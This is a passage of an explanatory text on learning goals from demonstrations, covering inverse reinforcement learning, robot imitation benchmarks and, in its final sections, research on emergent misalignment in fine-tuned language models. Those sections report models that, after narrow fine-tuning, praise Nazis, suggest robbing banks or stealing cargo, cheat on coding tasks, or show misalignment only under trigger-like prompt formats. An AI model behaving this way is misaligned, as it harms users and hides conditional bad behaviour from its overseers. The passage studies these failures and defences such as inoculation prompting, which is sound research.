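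A program can infer far less about the rewards from a single maze. In simulated mazes with rewards between 0 and 10, Amin and Singh's best estimate from one maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

Their method assumes that the mouse always chooses optimally and that the experimenter knows how patient it is. If γ is really 0.9, the same choice means that y is worth at least 48% as much as x. In this example, a small error in γ makes only a small difference. But Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the standard models of behaviour, even a tiny error in γ, or in the model of how actions change the world, can lead the learner to a badly wrong answer for some rewards.

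This is a worst-case result, so typical errors may be milder. But Skalse and Abate also show that even a correct model of behaviour and unlimited data from one environment can leave too many possible rewards to guarantee good behaviour in an environment that works differently. This matters for robots because the main reason to infer a goal was to help them act well in new environments.

### Telling goals from mistakes

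Suppose a person tidying up always looks for the spoons in the wrong drawer first. A learner has to decide whether the person likes opening that drawer or keeps making the same mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can settle such questions. Even a learner that knows what a person would do in every possible situation still has to divide this behaviour into a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions). Any reward can be paired with some planner that produces exactly the observed behaviour.

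Suppose a person always puts the red block in the bin. They may want it there and be good at getting what they want. They may want it kept out and be so bad at planning that they always do the opposite. Or they may want nothing and simply act this way. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so a robot that only had to copy the person could use any of them. But if the robot infers that the person wants the block kept out, and pursues that goal with its own competent planner, it will take the block out of the bin.

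Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help separate the sensible explanation from its opposite, because the two are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward. Turning the sensible explanation into its opposite takes very little code, since the program only has to reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back.

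The explanation that the person wants nothing does even better. A program that specifies any planner and reward needs only a short addition to calculate the resulting behaviour and present it as a fixed planner with a reward of zero, so this explanation is never much longer than the simplest one available. The same is true of the explanation that the person is rewarded for whatever they do, and so never makes a mistake.

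Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than these, because it has to specify when people go wrong and by how much. They support this with examples, such as evidence that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The rest of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

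They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else was trying to do. One candidate is noisy rationality, which rules out the possibility that someone always does the opposite of what they want. But it treats mistakes as random, so a learner that relies on it may conclude that the person likes the wrong drawer.

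This argument holds even if the learner has complete knowledge of the person's behaviour, so watching the person in more situations can't answer it. Asking the person seems more promising. An answer is also behaviour, so the learner has to assume that people generally try to say what they want. That is much easier to accept than the assumption that people nearly always act in their own best interest.

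### Testing whether a program has understood the task

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tests whether imitators can carry a demonstrator's intention over to new settings. In its eight tasks, a simulated robot with a gripper moves around a flat workspace containing coloured blocks and regions. The tasks include pushing a block into the opposite corner, arranging blocks in a line, and sorting them by shape.

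For each task, the programs learned from ten demonstrations with the same starting arrangement. The researchers chose arrangements that would let a human observer work out the goal. They then tested the programs after changing one thing at a time, such as the blocks' colours, shapes or positions. Other tests varied the friction and motor strength, or changed the blocks' number, colours, shapes and positions all at once. As in the later tests of robots that follow instructions, some changes call for a new action and others don't. A block's colour matters if the task is to match it to a region, but not if the task is to push it into a corner.

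Toyer and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a second network to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the demonstrator's and rewards the robot for behaviour that the network classifies as the demonstrator's. This learned reward encourages the robot to resemble the demonstrator in the original setting rather than to achieve a goal. The table shows average scores across the tasks, where 1 is a perfect performance and 0 is the score for doing nothing.

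| | Original setting | Objects moved slightly | Positions randomised | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Cloning, several tasks at once | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Cloning, fixed camera | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial, several tasks at once | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
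| Adversarial, fixed camera | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The programs had overfitted to the demonstration setting, especially to where things were. When positions were random or the number of blocks changed, scores were near zero in all but two tasks. In a task where the robot had to remove the one block that didn't match its region, it drove in much the same arc wherever it started. When a block had a new colour, the robot sometimes froze or went the wrong way. By contrast, 14-month-old infants can repeat what they have seen someone do with an object even if its colour and shape have changed.

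Training a policy on several tasks at once mostly didn't help and sometimes made it perform worse. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the policy may have used colour to tell which task it was doing, much as later robots used the camera angle. Rotating and shifting the training images helped the policy handle small changes in position, but altering their colours did little to help it handle new colours.

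The choice of camera made a clearer difference. The robot saw the world from its own position except in the rows marked "fixed camera". When it had to drive into a region, it tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then go forward, which works wherever the region is. With a camera fixed on the workspace, the robot often spun in place or got stuck in a corner. Here, the robot's own viewpoint provided a good inductive bias without any inference about goals.

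The benchmark provides less evidence about inverse reinforcement learning itself. Toyer and colleagues tried an older method that infers a reward, but couldn't get it to work on most of the tasks.

### Language models as a source of assumptions

Researchers have since used language models as another way to supply assumptions about what people want. Hwang and colleagues studied a robot that carries a mug past a laptop. They describe each moment with 19 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and the laptop, and use a language model to mark which numbers matter, given the person's instruction. They then train the reward function to explain the demonstrations well and to stay the same when an irrelevant number changes.

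In simulation, a method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant worked well when the marks were correct but badly when the language model made them, because a wrong mark permanently removed information. With a penalty, the reward function can still use a wrongly marked number if the demonstrations strongly support doing so.

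People's instructions can be vague too. If someone only says "stay away", the language model compares the demonstrated route with the shortest one between the same two points. A detour around a laptop suggests that the person meant "stay away from the laptop". In a test with six simple preferences, each about a single object, the model's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a similar comparison to find a more general goal. Suppose a person shows a robot how to put a paintbrush in a bag, and the robot later finds a dish scrubber, a toothbrush and some modelling clay. If the person was packing art supplies, the robot should take the clay, even though the scrubber looks most like the brush and "toothbrush" is the most similar word. GIFT uses the language model to put the goal into words and identify which new objects play the same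 role as the old ones, so the robot can score the clay with the reward it learned for the brush. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by name.

The ambiguity remains. A person who packs a paintbrush may be gathering art supplies, which would include the clay, or only painting supplies, which would not. Amin and colleagues use this pair of goals to show that similarity depends on intent. If the robot has seen only the brush being packed, the language model has to guess. Its guess may well be better than one based on appearance, because the model was trained on a great deal of human writing, but it comes from the model's assumptions and not from the demonstration.

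Researchers also apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a method that infers a reward from expert answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers teaches a model to produce similar ones, but doesn't yield an objective that people can inspect or use to choose between new answers. To keep the reward easy to inspect, the method uses only a small set of features that developers choose beforehand, so it has the same limitation as the templates that experts wrote for the PR2 robot.

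A goal stated in words is of little use to a robot that can't tell when it has achieved that goal. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model watch a simulated robot and judge whether it had completed its task. The model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up an object it was supposed to place somewhere. A robot trained on these judgments in a task with a nut collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

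The researchers' remedy uses a few demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. A second model repeatedly rewrites the instruction, and the program keeps each version that improves the score

correct rejections + 0.01 × correct successes

where both terms are shares between 0 and 1. In a task that involved moving a can, false reports of success fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of real successes that the model recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. The small weight explains why. An instruction that made the model reject everything would score 1.000, and the chosen one scores only 1.007. To avoid ending up with an instruction that rejects everything, the researchers repeat the search several times from different starting points.

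Those percentages come from the same demonstrations the program used to choose the instruction, but the robots' own results also improved. For a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, training with the refined instruction worked about as well as training with a handwritten success test.

A refined instruction could call a blue stick red, apparently because the gripper affected how the stick looked to the model. Such wording improved the judgments on the demonstrations, but it depends on an incidental feature of the images. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that their method could overfit in this way and fail if the visual conditions change. They suggest recording the demonstrations from several camera angles.

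## Robots that learn from one demonstration or a few corrections

Some recent robots learn a task from a single demonstration, which gives them no variation to learn from, or stop making a mistake after a few corrections. They get the missing information from assumptions their designers built in or from earlier training on other tasks. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a packing robot that can already grasp every part but doesn't know the packing order, so a demonstration has to supply only that.

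### Reaching freely, then replaying the contact

*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) presents Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer, a method that assumes the path of the hand matters only while the robot is manipulating the target object. The method splits each task into two phases. During alignment, the robot moves its hand, or an object it is holding, into position relative to the target object. Only the final position and orientation matter in this phase, because a plug, for example, can reach the front of a socket by many routes. During interaction, the robot manipulates the object by closely replaying the demonstrated movement.

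The person therefore records only the interaction. They place the robot's hand where the contact movement should begin and start recording there, so the first recorded pose is the one the robot later has to reach.

For each new attempt, the robot retrieves one of its stored demonstrations. It first uses the wording of the request to find demonstrations of the same skill, such as opening a bottle. Among these, it picks the one in which the object's shape and pose were most similar to what the camera sees now. A pose estimator then compares the two 3D views of the object and calculates how it has moved and turned since the demonstration. If T_change stands for that movement, the hand should start at

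T_new = T_change × T_demonstration

If someone slides a toaster 20 cm to the right, the hand starts 20 cm further right, and if someone turns the toaster, the hand's starting pose turns with it. The robot plans its own route to this pose and then repeats the hand's recorded velocities.

This design treats the robot's pose relative to the object and the whole movement during contact as essential, and the route to the object as incidental. The program isolates the target object from the rest of the camera image, so a bowl that always stands beside a cup can't cause errors.

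The researchers ran 3,450 trials on a real robot arm with 70 objects. They tried behavioural cloning and retrieval for each half of the task, and compared the four combinations with a single cloned policy that learned the whole movement. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, splitting the task made learning about ten times as data-efficient. Splitting helped even when cloned networks of the same design handled both halves. Using retrieval for both halves worked best, and did better with three demonstrations per task than any other method with 50.

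This advantage should shrink as the data grow. The split methods improved quickly up to ten demonstrations and levelled off near 50, while the single policy improved faster between 10 and 50. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the single policy to overtake the others eventually, because it can use what different demonstrations have in common. When they spread 150 demonstrations over 50 tasks instead of 10, the single policy improved on the tasks it had trained on, but retrieval got worse. With more objects in its collection, the robot sometimes had to choose between a recording of the right object in a very different pose and one of a different object in a similar pose.

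### A thousand tasks and where replay fails

The researchers then spent 17 hours teaching the robot 1,000 tasks, with one demonstration each. Over two trials per task, it succeeded 78.25% of the time. On 100 further tasks with new objects, it succeeded 68% of the time. Besides the demonstration, the robot relied on networks trained on other data to isolate objects, match shapes and estimate poses.

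Many of the failures follow from the built-in assumptions. The pose estimator relies on an object's overall shape, so it could miss a kettle's spout, in effect treating it as incidental, and line up the hand back to front. Plugs and small keys need millimetre precision, and a robot replaying a recording can't correct an error once it has started. Replay also often failed when the robot had to lift a backpack's flap with a book, because flaps behave differently from one backpack to another. About two-thirds of the failures began before the robot moved, when the program isolated the object badly, retrieved an unsuitable demonstration or misjudged the pose.

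The split should also fail when the route to the object matters. Someone who carries a full mug to a table keeps it upright all the way. If the recording starts just before the mug touches the table, it leaves this out, and the robot's planner might tilt the mug.

Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026), in *Beyond Mimicry*, criticise imitators that retrieve the most similar example and repeat its action. They want robots to learn reusable steps and rules for combining them, and propose measuring how far a situation can differ from the training situations before success drops below a chosen level. The 68% success rate with new objects shows that replay can work in situations somewhat different from the demonstrations, but those tasks used the same general skills as the demonstrations. If a new object needs a movement halfway between two recordings, the robot still has to replay one of them.

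### Learning from takeovers

Tasks such as inserting plugs, where replay is weakest, are a good test for methods that learn from corrections. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, by Guo, Dong and colleagues, starts with a policy such as π0.5, which already makes roughly the right movement. A person watches the robot and takes control when it errs. A small added network learns from these takeovers, while the original policy, known as the base policy, stays unchanged. From then on, the robot carries out

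base action + correction

During a takeover, the correction to learn is the operator's action minus the action the base policy would have taken. If the base policy would have moved the hand to 30 cm and the operator moved it to 33 cm, the correction is 3 cm.

It seems natural to show the network the action it is supposed to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that this turns the problem into relearning the whole task. The network's error is

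(base action + correction) − operator's action

A correction network that can see the base policy's action can match any policy that predicts the operator's action directly. It outputs the direct policy's action minus the base action, so adding the base action back gives the same prediction, with the same error. The reverse also holds, so the best correction and the best direct policy are equally good, and each can be calculated from the other. A small network would have to learn the task from a few takeovers, in just the situations where a much larger policy had failed. Guo and colleagues class this as causal confusion, because the operator responds to the scene and not to the base policy's action.

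The theorem doesn't fully explain why hiding the base action helps, because it assumes the network can be any function of its inputs. Within one task, the base action depends only on the camera images and the robot's state, which the network also receives. If the base policy always responds to them in the same way, a flexible enough network could compute the base action from them and cancel it as before. Hiding the action probably helps in practice because learning to reproduce a large policy from a few takeovers is much harder than copying an action from the input.

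The training also limits how far each correction spreads. When nobody intervenes, the network trains on its own current output, and a penalty pulls its corrections towards zero. Corrections therefore stay small except in situations like those where someone took over. The method is designed to generalise narrowly, which makes sense if the base policy is usually right.

### Copying the path but not the pace

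People who steer a robot by remote control tend to slow down near the target. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of remote control rather than to the task, so they keep the operator's path but use the base policy's step length. Suppose the base policy would move 2 cm in one step and the operator moves 0.5 cm. The network learns to aim for the point 2 cm further along the operator's path, which the operator took four steps to reach. If less than 2 cm of the path remains, it aims for the end.

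The researchers tested these choices in a simulated task where a robot places a soft thermal pad on a target area:

| | Success | Overlap with target |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With corrections | 95.0% | 80.4% |
| Operator's pace copied too | 77.5% | 47.3% |
| Base action fed to the network | 40.0% | 50.9% |

The paper describes each figure as an average over ten trials, but ten trials can't produce a success rate of 57.5%. The experimenters may have run ten trials at each of four target positions. If so, the robot succeeded in seven fewer of the 40 trials when it copied the pace.

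With the base action as an input, the robot succeeded less often than it did with no corrections. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target and moved back and forth until time ran out. The average overlap was still better than with the base policy alone.

The designers chose to treat pace as incidental. If an operator moves a full cup slowly to avoid a spill, the same rule would discard the slow pace, even though it is essential to the task.

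A real robot arm had to insert three kinds of plug into a power strip. Its base policy had learned from five hours of demonstrations, and an operator then provided two hours of takeovers. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the base policy with two hours of takeovers, using a version of DAgger.

| | USB | Two-pin | Three-pin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10.0% |
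| Retrained with takeovers | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 20.0% |
| Added correction network | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 53.3% |

Ten trials per plug are too few to estimate the success rate for any one plug precisely. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 17% to 69%. Across all 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 26% for the base policy and 36% to 70% with corrections. Corrections therefore clearly raised the success rate, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

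### Training a robot to use a demonstration

A robot can also learn in context, meaning that it receives a demonstration as part of its input, or prompt, and acts on it without any change to its network. Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, trained policies to do this by giving them one demonstration of a task as the prompt and having them reproduce others of the same task. In one experiment, the robot watched a person draw a new figure once and had to redraw it on a board at a different angle.

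With the same total number of demonstrations, a policy copied new figures better when it was trained on more figures, with fewer demonstrations of each. Its errors kept falling until training covered about 1,000 figures.

A demonstration can be less useful than a short instruction when a robot has trained on too few tasks. Patel and colleagues trained a robot on only three ways to fold a sweater. It succeeded in 74 of 75 trials when they told it which fold to make, but in only 59 of 75 when they showed it. In 12 of the 16 failures after a demonstration, the robot did all or part of a different fold. It carried out these folds competently, so the problem was identifying the task. The demonstrations differed in length and in how the sweater lay, and the researchers suspect this made the intended fold harder to recognise.

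*ContextFlow* (2026) reports that a policy trained to use prompts did as well as larger models fine-tuned for each task, in simulation and on real robots. But *ICLR* (2026), another study of robot prompts, points out that the same actions can fit several goals in a cluttered scene, so a demonstration in the prompt can be as ambiguous as any other.

### Correcting a general model through its prompt

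General-purpose models can now control robots too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does this by calling functions that move the robot's hand to a chosen pose. Guo and colleagues couldn't retrain it, so they corrected it with text. After an operator took over and handed back control, the next prompt contained the model's last output and the robot's state at the start and end of the takeover. The correction network for the plugs had learned the operator's path but not the pace, whereas these prompts included neither.

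A type of failure usually stopped after it had prompted two or three takeovers. Success at putting a mug in a microwave in simulation rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. The researchers had chosen tasks that were hard for π0.5, but GPT-6 Astra was already so good at this one that it had little room to improve. Success at attaching a camera to a tripod rose from 0% to 50%, though the researchers tested only ten scenes.

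A demonstration in the prompt can also help. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, had GPT-6 Astra control a real two-armed robot in five tasks. It succeeded in 10 of 25 trials without a demonstration and in 20 of 25 with one. In one task, it had to move objects into a drawer from a cup that was too narrow for the gripper. It sometimes kept trying to pick the objects out when it had no demonstration, but with one it poured them into the drawer in all five trials.

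Zhou and colleagues also varied what the prompt contained, using 50 simulated trials for each version:

| Demonstration in the prompt | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| First and last images | 46% |
| Images from the whole video | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Movements and video images | 82% |
| Movements and written steps | 82% |
| Movements, video images and written steps | 86% |

The first and last images seem to have hurt performance, perhaps because the demonstration took place in a slightly different scene. The gap is only nine trials, so some of it may be chance. Written steps probably helped because whoever wrote them had already decided what mattered. In a task where the model had to take a bowl out of a drawer, both the video images and the written steps helped it choose the right bowl, but only the written steps led to a grasp that the cabinet didn't block.

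### What broad training settles

A model with broad training often needs only a few examples to work out what movement a task requires. However, Guo and colleagues observe that even fine-tuning on far more data doesn't guarantee precision.

Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, found the same contrast when they gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 five demonstrations of each task. GPT-6 Astra stacked cups in 8 of 10 trials but closed a lid in only 2, and Fable 5 never closed it. The researchers then added short recordings of a person correcting small errors, such as a misaligned gripper. With these corrections, GPT-6 Astra closed the lid in 5 trials and Fable 5 in 2.

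A model can also follow a demonstration too closely. In *RoboICL*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real robot arm and scored its progress from 0 to 100. Its average over three tasks rose from 14 without a demonstration to 63 with one and 79 with three. But when it had to fold a towel larger than the one in the demonstrations, its score fell from 100 to 40. It still attempted the diagonal fold but didn't reliably adapt its movements to the towel's size.

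Fine contact is harder still when it has to be fast, because an object that has started to slip keeps moving while the model computes what to do next. In a simulated task where the robot could hold the object still, Liu and colleagues' system put a coin through a narrow slot and earned full marks in 37 of 50 trials. It moved the coin a few millimetres at a time and looked again after each short series of movements. Simulated time didn't pass while the model computed. On Zhou and colleagues' real robot, repeated attempts and corrections could take about 20 minutes.

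Precision is also a problem. Zhou and colleagues designed 36 simulated scenes that required careful turning and alignment, such as getting a long bar through a narrow gap. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 4 scenes without demonstrations and 18 with demonstrations. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine general models on real robot arms. They concluded that the models could handle a variety of tasks, but not precisely or efficiently enough to finish within a practical number of actions.

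One way around the delay is to let the general model give instructions while a faster policy moves the arm. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 as the fast policy, using 40 demonstrations of each of four tasks, 20 from people and 20 generated by GPT-6 Astra. The fast policy succeeded in 41 of 80 trials by itself and in 52 with GPT-6 Astra's instructions. Successful attempts to fold a cloth took an average of 16 minutes with this combination and 31 when GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm directly. The fast policy also succeeded in 41 of 80 trials when all 40 demonstrations of each task came from people, so in this small test the generated examples were as useful as human ones.

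## Language models trained on narrow examples

GPT-6 Astra could follow a demonstration in its prompt without any change to its network. Developers also fine-tune language models on written examples, which changes the network and so can affect every later answer. A few thousand examples of one task can alter a model's answers on subjects that none of the examples mention. In other cases, the model's answers change little except in situations like those in the examples.

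This kind of fine-tuning is behavioural cloning. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The observation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Training lowers the average of

−log p(demonstrated token | text so far)

over all the tokens in the demonstrated answers. As with the cup-placing policy, nothing in the formula represents what the answers are for. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on programs with security flaws. These examples fit the rule "write insecure Python", but they also fit "write insecure code in any language", "harm the user without saying so" and "answer as a malicious person would". The loss doesn't distinguish between rules that give the demonstrated tokens the same probability, although the rules lead to very different answers to a medical question.

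### Insecure code and bad car advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The users hadn't asked for flaws and the answers didn't mention them. After this training, the model praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They describe an answer as misaligned if, for example, it shows an intent to harm people or recommends something illegal or unethical.

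*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from the original study. In one, the answers to the same requests contained secure code. In the other, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned.

The second control shows that the flawed code alone can't have caused the change. Betley's team suggested that the request explained the flaws, so there was no need to assume bad intentions. Rational imitation in infants is thought to work in much the same way. However, this control later turned out to be less conclusive than it first appeared.

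Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly could rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which were often cartoonish.

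A model can become broadly misaligned without examples to copy. Wang and colleagues also produced this effect in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by training it through trial and error with a reward for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so they infer that broad misalignment must be easy for training to reach, perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

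### Answering in character

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. A language model first learns to continue text by all sorts of people, real and fictional, and further training makes it answer as a helpful assistant. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes an account called *persona selection*, in which training the assistant to slip flaws into code is evidence about the assistant's character. The assistant may be malicious or sarcastic, or want to hurt the user, and such a character would also give bad answers on other subjects.

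Wang and colleagues looked for this character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased the most. A feature could become more active without causing the bad answers, so they tested the features by changing them directly. Adding certain features to the original model's internal state made it misaligned, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

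The feature with the strongest effect responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others relate to sarcasm. The reasoning models trained with rewards for wrong answers sometimes named a character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature analysis with four openly available models. Adding a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to the features that mattered and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

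Betley's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's life and tastes, such as a favourite composer, all of them true of Adolf Hitler. Owain Evans, who worked on both studies, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler when asked and talked about expanding Germany. The researchers had carefully kept politics out of the training data. They got a similar effect with US presidents, including some of the earliest.

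Each of these facts fits many people, so a person who checked the examples individually would find nothing to remove. But if one person in ten shared each answer and the answers were independent, ten answers would narrow eight billion people down to about one.

### Why not just learn the narrow habit?

A network could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing the rest of its behavior. Evans argues that this is unlikely because someone who sabotages Python programs but is otherwise kind and honest would be very odd, and hardly anyone like that appears in the text the model first learned from. A generally malicious character is more probable even before the narrow training begins.

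Suppose generally malicious people are a hundred times as common in that text as the odd saboteur. If both would write exactly the same code, the odds are still 100 to 1 after 6,000 examples, just as the odds didn't change for the person who always put the cup in the nearest place. But most malicious people wouldn't sabotage every program. Even if they did so 99% of the time, the probability of 6,000 flawed programs would be 0.99⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶, making the odd saboteur by far the more likely explanation. So the argument seems to work only if the model can combine a malicious character with a fixed coding habit. Evans himself says that nobody has a full explanation.

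Some results fit poorly with the idea of a single evil character. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also became misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. They suggest that the model somehow picks up malice from the unpopular answers, but those answers may cause misalignment simply because they don't sound like the usual assistant. Different training sets also lead to different kinds of bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

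*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. When fine-tuned models filled in questionnaires as various characters, they chose extreme ratings more often and answered repeated questions less consistently. In one large model, the internal differences between characters also varied along fewer dimensions than before. Both this and the first explanation could be true, since a model could drift towards a villainous character and also become worse at playing others.

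A model's associations with a behaviour also seem to matter. Researchers at Anthropic found broad misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the misalignment disappeared when the researchers trained the model on documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour in general. This fits the character explanation well, because cheating no longer suggested anything about the character of whoever was doing it.

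### Good examples can hide the bad ones

Real training sets contain mostly good examples, which at first seem to cancel out a few bad ones. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. It then gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

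Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the same sort of test questions, unrelated to code, with and without an instruction to put the answer in a Python template. The instruction made the prompts look more like the training data.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction, up to 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
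| Python template, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python template, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The figures are the shares of misaligned answers. Anyone who tested only the ordinary questions would have concluded that the good examples had worked.

Good examples can rule out an assistant that is malicious everywhere, but not one that is malicious whenever the prompt looks like the coding examples, because none of the good examples look like that. The robot arm filmed with two cameras had the same problem.

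Training on good examples afterwards helped more. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python template, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, though that was still about ten times the rate without the template.

They also tried a mixture with a single format. All the examples were recipes, but those with fish contained a poisonous ingredient. When poisoned recipes made up 20% of the training set, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. Evans mentions a suggestion to steal cargo from ships.

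Like the robot with the books, this model generalised both too widely and too narrowly. It extended the bad behaviour from poisoned food to stealing cargo, which has nothing to do with cooking, but didn't extend the good behaviour from the other recipes to conversations about the sea.

The control with the legitimate reason had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that control's examples, then wrapped the test questions in text about preparing materials for a class, for legitimate purposes only. The share of misaligned answers rose from almost zero to 7.1%. It stayed near zero for models trained on secure code, so the wording alone didn't cause the rise. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. The innocent explanation had therefore kept GPT-4.1 from becoming misaligned in general, but the model still sometimes gave misaligned answers when prompts resembled that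 explanation.

### Marking what not to copy

If an explanation in the request can limit what a model learns, developers can add one on purpose. In inoculation prompting, they begin each training example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave that instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues tested this on two traits that always occurred together. They rewrote the answers to short maths problems so that all were in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When each training example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals.

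More examples of the same kind could not have separated these traits, just as they could not have separated the cup from the bowl beside it. The instruction separated them without changing any of the answers, but someone had to know which trait was unwanted and describe it.

Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Suppose the model chooses only between English and Spanish, and gives Spanish a probability of p. Training then raises the score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 1% without the instruction, 1 − p is 0.99. If the instruction raises p to 98%, 1 − p falls to 0.02, and training raises the score about a fiftieth as much. The instruction doesn't make the capital letters less surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

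The meaning of the instruction matters. For insecure code, the researchers compared an instruction saying that the model's code often has subtle errors with a very similar one that didn't mention errors. Only the first prevented emergent misalignment. Even "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented it, both for insecure code and for unpopular tastes. The models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed, so it had prevented only the broader misalignment.

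In another test, researchers first taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" was less effective, although the model had learned, in the same way, that Alice writes in capitals.

The unwanted trait can still come back. Tan and colleagues found that telling a model that it writes insecure code could bring out broad misalignment despite the inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with harmless-sounding instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

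They also tried to inoculate a model against the Hitler facts. In this version, the 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format, and the training set included 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when a question asked for that format. When the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. But when they used the same instruction in the test, the rate was close to 100% (excluding one model whose inoculation had failed).

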